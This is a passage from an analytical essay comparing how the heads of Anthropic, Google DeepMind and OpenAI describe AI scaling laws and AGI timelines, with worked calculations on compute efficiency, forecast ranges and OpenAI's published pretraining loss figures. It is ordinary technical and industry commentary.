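Amodei also cannot explain why the curves are so smooth. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has tried to explain it through the geometry of the data. Amodei told Fridman his guess, which he called "pure speculation", that language contains patterns of every degree of rarity, from the order of nouns and verbs to the theme of a paragraph, and that each increase in size lets a network pick up rarer ones. He conceded that he had only past experience as a reason to expect the next two years to resemble the last ten. In the 2020 scaling paper they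 co-wrote, he and Kaplan were more cautious about how far its laws could extend than Amodei has been in interviews.

### How reinforcement learning joined the hypothesis

Amodei says his hypothesis always covered reinforcement learning, and the inclusion of the loss function on his 2023 list supports that claim. His view of how much compute to spend on it has changed more. He told Patel that when he looked at GPT-3 in 2020, he thought it had learned much of the essence of language, and he wondered whether it would be more efficient to spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Pretraining then kept producing gains, which he counted among the things he had failed to foresee.

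By 2023 Amodei had taken the opposite view, which has held up less well than his 2020 hunch. When Patel asked about long tasks, on which models lost their train of thought, Amodei said that these would depend on reinforcement learning, but that he didn't expect it to need "a substantial amount of additional compute". Less than eighteen months later he wrote that companies were rushing to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

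He told Fridman that scaling is like a chemical reaction with three ingredients: bigger networks, more data and longer training. If one runs out, the reaction stops. In 2024 people worried about running out of data. He suggested that models could make their own, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had done by playing Go against itself without learning from human games. He considered reasoning models another way around the shortage. He added that Anthropic had seen "similar types of scaling laws" wherever it had measured the later stages of training.

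In February 2026 Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the ones for pretraining. Amodei answered that other companies had shown scores on mathematics contests rising with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. He gave no figures. This pattern is also a weaker finding than the loss curves, because scores depend on the choice of test and can't rise above 100%.

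Patel also raised the objection, in the spirit of the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, that if these systems could really learn as people do, companies wouldn't have to build special practice environments to teach them Excel or web browsing. Amodei replied that GPT-1, trained largely on fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2, trained on a broad scrape of the internet, did. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model of that period would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as it expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

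The analogy is imperfect because GPT-2 got its variety from text already on the internet, whereas somebody has to build each reinforcement learning task and a way of grading it. Amodei himself made a similar point in 2023, when he said that next-word prediction is "there for you" and that designing rewards would slow things down.

### Three dynamics, and why cheaper training costs more

Amodei gave his fullest written account of scaling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released models close to the American ones in some respects, and reported a training cost of about $6 million for one of them. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's results were not unusual, and described three dynamics to explain why.

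Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has described scaling laws as the pattern that more training gives smoothly better results. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

**Shifting the curve.** Amodei says new ideas and better hardware lower the cost of a given result. He calls an idea that halves the cost a 2x "compute multiplier". He says laboratories regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x.

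**Shifting the paradigm.** Occasionally developers start scaling something new. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 reinforcement learning on chains of thought became a new focus. When developers have just begun scaling a new method, raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million is enough for huge gains, so several companies could briefly build good reasoning models.

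In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms multiplied efficiency by 1.68 a year, doubling it every 16 months. His guess for 2025, which apparently includes hardware gains, was about 4x a year, or a doubling every six months. Over three years, a dollar would go 4.7 times as far at the first rate and 64 times as far at the second. In his coding illustration, a company with a fixed budget would gain 4.5 points a year at the first rate and 12 at the second.

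Amodei also expected spending to rise. He told Fridman that leading models cost roughly $1 billion in 2024 and that companies would want $100 billion clusters by 2027. The comparison is loose because a cluster trains more than one model, but taken at face value it is a hundredfold increase. Combined with the 64-fold efficiency gain, that makes 6,400-fold, or nearly four tenfold steps in three years, and he thinks one such step may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD. On his own figures, clever ideas and better chips contribute almost as much as money does, so "all the cleverness" matters over time, even if no single trick matters much.

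He used the 4x figure to judge DeepSeek. A year's progress should make a model of the same quality about 4 times cheaper, and he estimated that DeepSeek-V3 was worse than the American models by a factor of about 2 on the curve, so a cost 8 times lower would be "on trend". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". The 8x figure is slightly generous, because elsewhere in the essay he puts DeepSeek only seven to ten months behind. Over that period, a 4x yearly rate gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 with the factor of 2 included. That implies an American cost of $27 million to $38 million, which still fits his figure for Sonnet. His conclusion therefore holds, although the factor of 2 is his own judgement of a competitor.

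If training gets cheaper so quickly, one might expect companies to spend less on it. Amodei argues that they spend more, because the value of a more intelligent system is so high that they pour the savings into a better model. Whether he is right depends on how value grows with capability. Suppose that a company spends R, that efficiency gains make each dollar do the work of m dollars, and that capability rises with the logarithm of m × R:

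- If the company wants only a fixed level of capability, its spending falls by a factor of m.
- If each step of capability adds the same value, profit is k × ln(m × R) − R, where k is a constant. This is highest when R = k, whatever m is. The company spends the same as before and gets a better model.
- If each tenfold step doubles the value, the best budget grows as m^0.43. A fourfold efficiency gain raises spending by about 80%.
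- If each tenfold step multiplies the value by more than ten, there is no best budget, and the company should spend whatever it can raise.

Amodei's wording in the essay, that spending is "limited only by the company's financial resources", describes the last case. It is also the condition that Altman's argument for exponential investment needs, and Amodei offers no more measurement of it than Altman does. By February 2026 he was describing something closer to the case before it. Because returns are logarithmic, he told Patel, a company already spending $50 billion a year on training might do better to put the next $20 billion into serving customers or hiring engineers. (He also fears that a company which buys computing for revenue that arrives a year late could go bankrupt.)

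### The dates and their hedges

Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means many copies of a system that meets his definition of powerful AI. He used the phrase in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

| Date | Forecast | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, to Patel | In two or three years, a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | It might not be able to take over AI research or seriously change the economy |
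| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as he recalled it to Patel | Powerful AI in 2026, maybe 2027 | A hunch that could be off by a year or two |
| November 2024, to Fridman | 2026 or 2027 | Only if the curves continue, and there are still "worlds where it doesn't happen in 100 years" |
| January 2025, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, in 2026–2027 | "Most likely" |
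| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI in as little as one to two years | "May" |
| February 2026, to Patel | One to two years, maybe one to three | About 50/50, with 90% for ten years |

He sounded most confident in January 2025, when he was arguing for export controls on chips, a policy that matters most if powerful AI is close. The latest date in the range has since moved from 2027 to early 2029.

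News reports tend to remove the hedges from Amodei's forecasts. On 27 January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that his new essay said powerful AI may arrive as soon as the next one to two years. Another Fortune (2026) article, published the same day, reported him as writing that AI as capable as all humans *will* arrive within two years. The second article also covers his appearance at the World Economic Forum in Davos the week before, where he predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within one to five years. That range is wider, and the forecast concerns what employers will do as well as what AI will be able to do. In the World Economic Forum podcast of his Davos session with Hassabis, he spoke of hopes of curing cancer and eradicating tropical diseases, but also of "immense and grave risks".

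In February he told Patel that "one to three years" was about as likely as not, which puts the chance at 50% by early 2029. He gave 90% for ten years, or early 2036, leaving a 40% chance for the seven years in between. Later in the same conversation he raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%", so these numbers probably reflect his mood more than a calculation. Anthropic's formal position is more definite than either estimate. As Patel reminded him, the company had predicted systems matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027.

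### "Near the end of the exponential"

Amodei told Patel that what had surprised him most in three years was how few people recognised "how close we are to the end of the exponential". He meant that models were nearing the top of the range of human ability, not that progress was about to stop. They had gone from the level of a clever high-school student to that of a college student and were starting on PhD and professional work. Later in the interview he said that the exponential will continue and that models will go on getting smarter even after there is a country of geniuses. He said that this country doesn't exist yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if it did.

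He does expect the training budget to level off eventually, leaving further progress to better algorithms. The industry's computing capacity was growing about threefold a year, from 10–15 gigawatts under construction in 2026 to perhaps 300 in 2029, at a cost of trillions of dollars a year. He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, but even an economy growing that fast couldn't support a yearly tripling for long.

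He also expects the use of models to grow fast but lag behind their capabilities, because large companies have to clear legal and security checks and retrain thousands of staff. Patel called this explanation "cope", arguing that an AI ought to be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a firm's entire internal record in minutes. Amodei answered that big firms adopt even Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months later than start-ups do, although a developer can set it up very quickly.

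### The obstacles he still names

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei named running out of data, running out of compute and needing a new architecture as the things that might stop progress, but he thought each was unlikely to. In 2026, his doubts were mostly about particular kinds of task.

His main doubt concerned work that is hard to check. Code either runs or it doesn't, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal, and he expected models to do software engineering from end to end within one or two years. Planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR or writing a novel provides no such signal. He was "almost certain" that skill would carry over from tasks that are easy to check to those that aren't, and said that it already does to a substantial degree. But he attributed about half of his remaining 10% of doubt to this problem, and the other half to events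 such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories.

Patel pressed Amodei harder on whether models can learn on the job. A video editor who has worked for Patel for six months knows his taste and his audience, but Patel couldn't get a model to improve in that way even on simple text tasks. Amodei answered that a model can read a million words of background at once, which might take a person days or weeks, and that this may provide most of what people gain by learning on the job. If it doesn't, he saw a good chance that somebody would solve continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning as it works, within a year or two. Patel replied that reading background works well for coding agents because a codebase is already a written record of the job, which few other jobs have. Amodei responded that the model then has everything it needs in front of it. That is true for coding,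 but it doesn't show that a video editor's knowledge is written down anywhere.

He also wants models to become more reliable at using a computer. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of this, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. He admits it is a "genuine puzzle" that models need trillions of words when people need far fewer. He suspects that pretraining does some of the work that evolution did for the human brain, and that the puzzle may not matter in practice. His confidence comes largely from experience. Critics once said that models could handle syntax but not meaning, then sentences but not paragraphs, and then that they couldn't reason, and in his telling each of these limits disappeared as the models grew. The same history also supports Patel's worry that after each solved problem people notice another they had overlooked.

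### From bigger models to AI that builds AI

In 2023, Amodei described a "snowball" in which models help to make better models, but he rated Claude as roughly an intern in most areas and was sceptical of any precise forecast. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that this feedback loop may be "only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next, according to quotations collected in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. The same essay describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities behind the swings in public mood. The annotator of the quotations calls this a reinterpretation of the scaling laws, much as people have redefined Moore's law so that it still holds. The criticism is fair, since the original laws related loss to measured quantities of compute and data, and "cognitive capabilities" over time is a much looser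 measure.

Amodei's evidence for the loop in February 2026 was modest. He said that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but called this "a very weak criterion". He estimated that coding models made the work as a whole perhaps 15–20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that inside Anthropic the benefit was "really unambiguous" and showed up in the models it launched. The launches are weak evidence of that benefit, because the company was also spending far more on compute.

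Writing most of the code can coexist with so small a speed-up because of Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did half the work instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. A company would speed up by 20% if AI took over one-sixth of the work completely, and tenfold if AI took over 90%. For one generation of AI to build the next on its own, AI's share would have to approach 100%, including the choice of what to research. If the gain in speed kept tripling every six months, as it roughly had, research would be going nearly six times faster by August 2027, but that projection is based on two estimates, both of them Amodei's own impressions.

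The argument has changed along with the evidence. In the 2017 hypothesis, clever methods matter less than the compute and data that people supply. AI that does research, however, raises output mainly by finding more clever methods, the second of the three dynamics. If efficiency gains kept pace exactly with research speed, a 15–20% speed-up in research would raise the yearly gain from 4x to about 5x, and a doubling would raise it to 16x. The gains would probably be smaller, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. Amodei expected a "soft takeoff", steep but smooth, though by September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for limits on the pace. His near dates now depend partly on AI speeding up AI research, so a laboratory could double its training budget on schedule and still miss them if the last part of the research proves hard to hand over to AI.

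## What has Google DeepMind said about scaling and AGI?

On 14 May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a lead researcher at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" DeepMind had recently released Gato, a single model that could do hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. De Freitas was replying to a columnist who had compared Gato to a console with 600 games stored on it, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* (2022) reprints the thread.

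The rest of the thread is milder than the slogan, which sounds like the scaling hypothesis in its plainest form. De Freitas wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, handle more kinds of data and have "smarter memory". They also had to learn "on/offline", which probably means from live experience as well as recorded data. He wanted more research on these problems and gave the example of S4, an architecture for very long sequences. So his idea of "scale" had room for new architectures, though he thought "philosophy about symbols" was unnecessary.

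At least one DeepMind colleague, Murray Shanahan, disagreed in public. He saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would produce human-level generalisation, according to Marcus's *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. Shanahan had also posted a conversation in which Flamingo, another DeepMind model, badly misinterpreted a picture. Marcus was glad that the laboratory had no consensus, though he admitted that de Freitas knew size alone wouldn't be enough.

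### "One or two more big breakthroughs"

The view of Hassabis, who ran the laboratory until August 2026, is somewhere between the two. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reported that he said at the company's San Francisco event in December 2025 that large language models need, at a minimum, to scale up. He guessed that AGI would also take "one or two more big breakthroughs", each on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016.

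He was more specific the next month, in an interview with Big Technology at Davos. He was sure that large foundation models (general-purpose models such as Gemini) would be the key component of AGI, and disagreed with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks they are a dead end. For him, the only debate was whether they are "a key component or the only component". If pushed, he would say that one or two big innovations are still missing. This puts him closer to Altman and Amodei than to LeCun.

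He also said that DeepMind has enough researchers to pursue scaling and new ideas "with maximum force", and that scaling itself involves innovation. This makes his prediction as hard to check as the broad claim that known methods are enough. De Freitas treated better memory as a scaling problem, whereas Hassabis lists it among the gaps that may need a breakthrough, so if somebody solves it next year, both could claim to have been right. (DeepMind's own safety researchers, in a paper of April 2025, planned on the assumption that AI would keep developing within the present paradigm.)

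### What today's models lack

Hassabis defines AGI more strictly than Altman does, as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Kahn (2026) reported this definition in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, along with Hassabis's judgement that current systems are "nowhere near" AGI. By this definition, current systems could be extremely useful and still be far from AGI.

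In the first months of 2026 he named these gaps:

- Models don't keep learning after their release. At a summit in New Delhi in February he said that they are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).
- They need many examples where a person needs a few, and their long-term memory is poor.
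- They are inconsistent, which he calls "jagged intelligence". A DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet such models still get elementary mathematics wrong.
- They can plan for short-term goals but not for long tasks.
- They can work on a conjecture that somebody gives them, but they don't come up with the question or the hypothesis.

Some of these gaps count more against scaling than others. Inconsistency and weak planning may shrink as models improve, since a modest gain in reliability at each step makes a large difference over a long task. But continual learning requires a change of method or a workaround, such as the long background texts that Amodei suggested, because a released model's parameters stay fixed however many it has.

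Nobody can grade original hypotheses quickly, which is the difficulty Amodei named. Hassabis made a similar point about natural science at Davos, saying that checking a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics may take an experiment (World Economic Forum transcript). On this reading, two of the gaps require real invention, which would fit Hassabis's count of one or two breakthroughs.

### The general-relativity test

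Hassabis has proposed testing the last of these abilities by training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein reached in 1915. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes this version. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* profile of him from that October, the model knows what people knew in 1901 and must reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

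The test is appealing because the examiner knows the answer and the model can't have read it. Most tests of originality don't meet both conditions. A published answer may be in the training data, and when no answer has been published, experts may take years to judge what the model proposes.

The cutoff date greatly affects how much help the model gets from Einstein's own work. By 1911 he had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model with that cutoff would have these first steps, but would still have to work out curved space-time and the equations. In the 1905 version, the model would have none of Einstein's work on the problems he solved that year.

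Anyone who ran the test would also have much less text to train on. Suppose that 50 billion clean tokens survive from before 1911 (an invented figure). DeepMind's 2022 formula then gives a data penalty of

410.7 / (50 billion)^0.28 ≈ 0.41

compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. The model would be a poor one by modern standards before anybody asked it about physics, and its failure might say more about the shortage of text than about creativity. A single modern preface or misdated scan, on the other hand, could give away the answer.

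The examiner must also decide what to ask. Requesting a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity would give away the question, and Hassabis considers coming up with the question much harder than answering it. If the examiner asks only for something new and important, the system may produce ten thousand theories, and someone would have to find the right one. Physicists of the time did have one good check, a small drift in Mercury's orbit that general relativity explains and Newton's theory didn't.

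Almost no human would pass this test, so a system that failed it could still match ordinary human ability, though it wouldn't be AGI as Hassabis defines it. Proving a famous conjecture wouldn't be enough to pass, however difficult the proof, because someone else posed the problem.

### From "5 to 10 years" to "two to three"

In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI was "5 to 10 years away", or between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. At Davos the moderator asked if he stood by his earlier estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". According to Kahn, he added that AGI wouldn't come from models built exactly like today's. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because 2030 is the early end of the range in the first and roughly the middle in the second.

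Reports from the New Delhi summit also differ. According to Observer, he said on 18 February that AGI was five to eight years away. According to The New Indian Express' *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), he said the next day that it could arrive within five years.

After that, his predicted dates for AGI moved earlier. In May he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take one, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The middle of his range had moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029, more than four years, in under eleven months. If his 50% figure better reflects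 what he thought in January, the change is only a year or two.

In May he explained this by citing growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. He pointed to agents, which were starting to work and which he could imagine being far more useful in another year. He had just said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", and he told Axios that he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. His dates are therefore partly warnings. In July, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), he wrote on X that AGI was probably only a few years away, but that nobody knows for certain what happens next and even the experts disagree.

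Confidence in the present path is in tension with the view that AGI needs another breakthrough as large as the transformer. A rough calculation shows how strong the tension is. Suppose such breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once every five years. The chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/5), and the chance of at least two is 1 − (1 + t/5) × e^(−t/5).

| Time allowed | At least one breakthrough | At least two | Average of the two |
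|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 63% | 26% | 45% |
| 2.5 years | 39% | 9% | 24% |

Someone unsure whether AGI needs one breakthrough or two would have put the chance of AGI within five years at about 45%, close to what Hassabis said at Davos. The same person would put the chance of AGI by the date Hassabis gave in October at only about 25%. For that chance to reach 50%, breakthroughs would have to come more than twice as often, or one of the missing ones would have to exist already. These estimates also allow no time for building on a breakthrough, though ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about five years after the transformer was introduced in 2017.

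An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, takes the same doubt further by suggesting that people forecast when researchers will solve the specific problems on Hassabis's list, instead of when AGI will arrive. It predicts that most people would then give later dates. Many of the problems are decades old. For instance, papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into smaller ones, go back to the early 1990s. The post also says that most of the new money goes into scaling language, image and video models, and very little into the missing science.

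I think this is a good objection to short timelines, though the age of the ideas alone proves less than it seems. Neural networks were also decades old when larger computers made them work. If the old ideas mostly lacked a capable model to build on, they may now succeed quickly.

Shane Legg's forecast has been steadier. For years he has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. In January 2026 he gave 50% for "minimal AGI", a system that handles standard human cognitive tasks, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Hassabis now gives nearly the same date for his Einstein standard, which is much harder to meet.

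### Kavukcuoglu takes over

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He told staff that AGI was close. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, whose next flagship model was running months late. Hassabis shortened his forecast in October, when he was no longer managing the models it depends on.

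Kavukcuoglu has talked less about dates than about AI helping to build AI. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times*, in an interview published on 30 November, that models increasingly help to develop their successors and that this self-improvement is behind the recent jump in Gemini's abilities. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) calls this "recursive self-improvement". That term usually means AI doing the research with little or no human help, but Kavukcuoglu said Google would keep people overseeing the process. Hassabis's phrase from May, "soft self-improvement", seems to fit better. He meant coding agents that make engineers much more productive.

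It is unclear how much of the jump came from self-improvement. In *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, a longer Arabic text of the interview, موريس reports that Kavukcuoglu also credited investments and bets that the laboratory chose six or seven months earlier, each of which gradually produced results. Alphabet was meanwhile spending about $205 billion that year on AI. Kavukcuoglu gave no figures to separate these causes. He also said the strategy had not changed, but acknowledged that Hassabis's own priorities had shifted away from frontier language models.

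### The three laboratories compared

The table compares the leaders' latest clear statements with the five claims. Leaders within a laboratory don't always agree, so the table names the speaker where that matters.

| Claim | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error falls predictably | Yes. Pachocki treats it as the best single measure of intelligence | Yes, sometimes to several significant figures (Amodei) | Yes. Its researchers added the floor to the formula |
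| Useful abilities follow | Yes, but nobody knew beforehand which would appear when | Yes, but specific abilities are hard to predict | Yes, but unevenly: "jagged intelligence" |
| Known methods are enough for AGI | Nearly. Altman expects many medium-sized breakthroughs and no big one | Probably. Continual learning may not need solving | Probably not. Hassabis expects one or two big breakthroughs |
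| AGI within a few years | Before the end of 2026, by Altman's own standard | About even odds by early 2029 (Amodei) | Late 2028 to late 2029 (Hassabis) |
| The spending is worth it | Altman sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop | Yes, but a company that buys too early could go bankrupt | Kavukcuoglu calls being at the frontier "priority zero" |

The labs differ most over whether known methods are enough to reach AGI, but the dates they give for it all fall within about three years of one another. This is partly because each date refers to a different kind of AGI, and partly because all three labs now expect AI to speed up AI research, so someone who thinks big ideas are missing can still expect them to be found soon. A near date used to suggest that the speaker believed in scaling, but by late 2026 it is much weaker evidence of that, because Hassabis gives one too.

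## What do measurements show about the returns to scale?

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were improving less than the companies had hoped. A month later Sutskever told NeurIPS, the main academic conference on machine learning, that the era of pretraining was ending because the internet had run out of new text. Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Lee in *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* that he thought people had missed a qualification. Sutskever had said that pretraining "as we know it" would end, meaning the easy growth from training on more of the internet.

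DeepMind's 2022 formula shows why the supply of text matters. Chinchilla's loss is 0.24 above the floor, and the formula attributes 0.16 of that to limited data. Without more text, even an infinitely large model could have removed only the remaining third.

The news reports rarely made clear what had slowed down. A model can disappoint because its loss is higher than the scaling laws predict, which would mean the laws are failing. It can also disappoint because users notice little benefit even though its loss fell as predicted, which would mean the laws hold but the link between loss and useful abilities is weaker than people had assumed. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened because the laboratories kept their loss figures secret.

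### Two disappointing models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, in February 2025. Altman warned at the launch that it was giant and expensive, that it wouldn't top the benchmarks and that the company had run out of graphics chips. Many users liked its writing, but smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming, and critics took this as a sign that scaling had stalled.

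GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-pro had scored 147.5 two months earlier, with a margin of error that reached above 151 and so included GPT-5's score. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it wasn't a test of what a larger training run would do.

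One explanation for why OpenAI trained a smaller model, despite believing in scaling, is that the returns to pretraining were exhausted. The other is that chips were scarce and OpenAI could get gains elsewhere with less compute.

The second explanation would work even if the returns to pretraining hadn't changed. Suppose that a pretraining run uses 100 units of compute and the reinforcement learning after it uses 1, and that a tenfold increase in either improves the model equally. The increase takes 900 more units for pretraining but only 9 for reinforcement learning, so a sensible developer would put the next 9 units into reinforcement learning. After two tenfold increases, reinforcement learning also uses 100 units and no longer has an advantage, so the developer has a reason to go back to pretraining.

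Chips were scarce only relative to demand. OpenAI puts its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, a 9.5-fold increase in two years. Its revenue grew tenfold over the same period. If serving customers took a constant share of the chips, the amount left for research also grew more than ninefold. That would have been enough for a bigger pretraining run, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the smaller run. OpenAI either preferred to use the chips for something else or tried to scale up pretraining and failed.

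### OpenAI publishes its loss figures

Pachocki published better evidence on 22 November 2026, as part of a proposal for common limits on development. It gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same data, a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that was kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

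Log-perplexity is the loss that the scaling laws describe, averaged over the tokens in the test. Raising e to the power of this average turns it into perplexity, which is easier to picture. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model equally uncertain. For GPT-4,

e^0.91 ≈ 2.48

so on average GPT-4 was as unsure of the next token as someone choosing at random among about two and a half options. At 0.76 the number is 2.14.

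| Log-perplexity | Effective choices per token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | New abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | More new abilities, of a kind OpenAI can't predict |

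Small differences within this range multiply over a passage, because the probability that a model gives to 100 tokens of code is the product of 100 separate probabilities. A model at 0.76 therefore gives the correct passage about 3.3 million (e^15) times the probability that GPT-4 does.

These figures also help explain the slowdown of 2024 and 2025. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, the base model of GPT-5.2 was barely better than that of GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. GPT-4.5 was therefore the largest advance in pretraining of its period, even though critics took it as proof of a stall. Its weakness was that it was less useful to users than a smaller model trained to reason.

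The chart is strong evidence that returns to scale have not run out, at least as measured by loss. If they had run out around GPT-4, neither GPT-4.5 nor the models of 2026 would have such low scores. The chart can't show whether OpenAI deliberately neglected pretraining in between.

### A sevenfold acceleration

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain plotted each model's score against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

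OpenAI expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of rate. The middle row of this table uses the average fall from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the model at 0.76, which OpenAI had by the autumn of 2026.

| Rate of fall | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year (METR, before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
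| 0.043 a year (average since GPT-4) | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.156 a year (METR, since February 2026) | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

Counting from the day OpenAI published its figures, the fast rate reaches 0.70 in April 2027 and the slow one in August 2029.

Two straight lines describe what happened only roughly. OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, stood still for nearly three years apart from GPT-4.5, and then improved sharply again. The first jump was 0.08, about as much as the slow rate would produce over the whole period from 2022 to early 2026. The slow rate therefore averages a jump and a standstill, and the fast rate is based on a few models released within about nine months.

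Release dates may also not reflect the pace of training progress, because a laboratory can hold back a finished model for months. If OpenAI had cut that delay by five months in 2026, the nine months of releases would represent fourteen months of training progress, and the fast rate would drop to about 0.10 a year. That is still more than four times the slow rate, so a shorter delay could explain only part of the acceleration.

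gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation and complains that METR's analysis should have included it. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and its date matches the bend in METR's plot. By then the company also had far more chips than its pretraining had been using, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The commenter puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves enough time for a large training run of the usual three or four months. He doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

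It is a good hypothesis because it uses only events that outsiders already knew about. It also makes the middle row of the table the best guide to the future. If 2026 combined a normal year's progress with two years of saved-up progress, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and 0.70 would be more than a year away. If AI's contribution to research caused the acceleration, the pace should hold or increase. OpenAI's next few base models should help to distinguish the two, though not immediately, since a backlog of chips could last through another training run. (The unreleased model that METR left out already scores lower than GPT-6.2.)

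### Could the curve be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. thezvi, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible.

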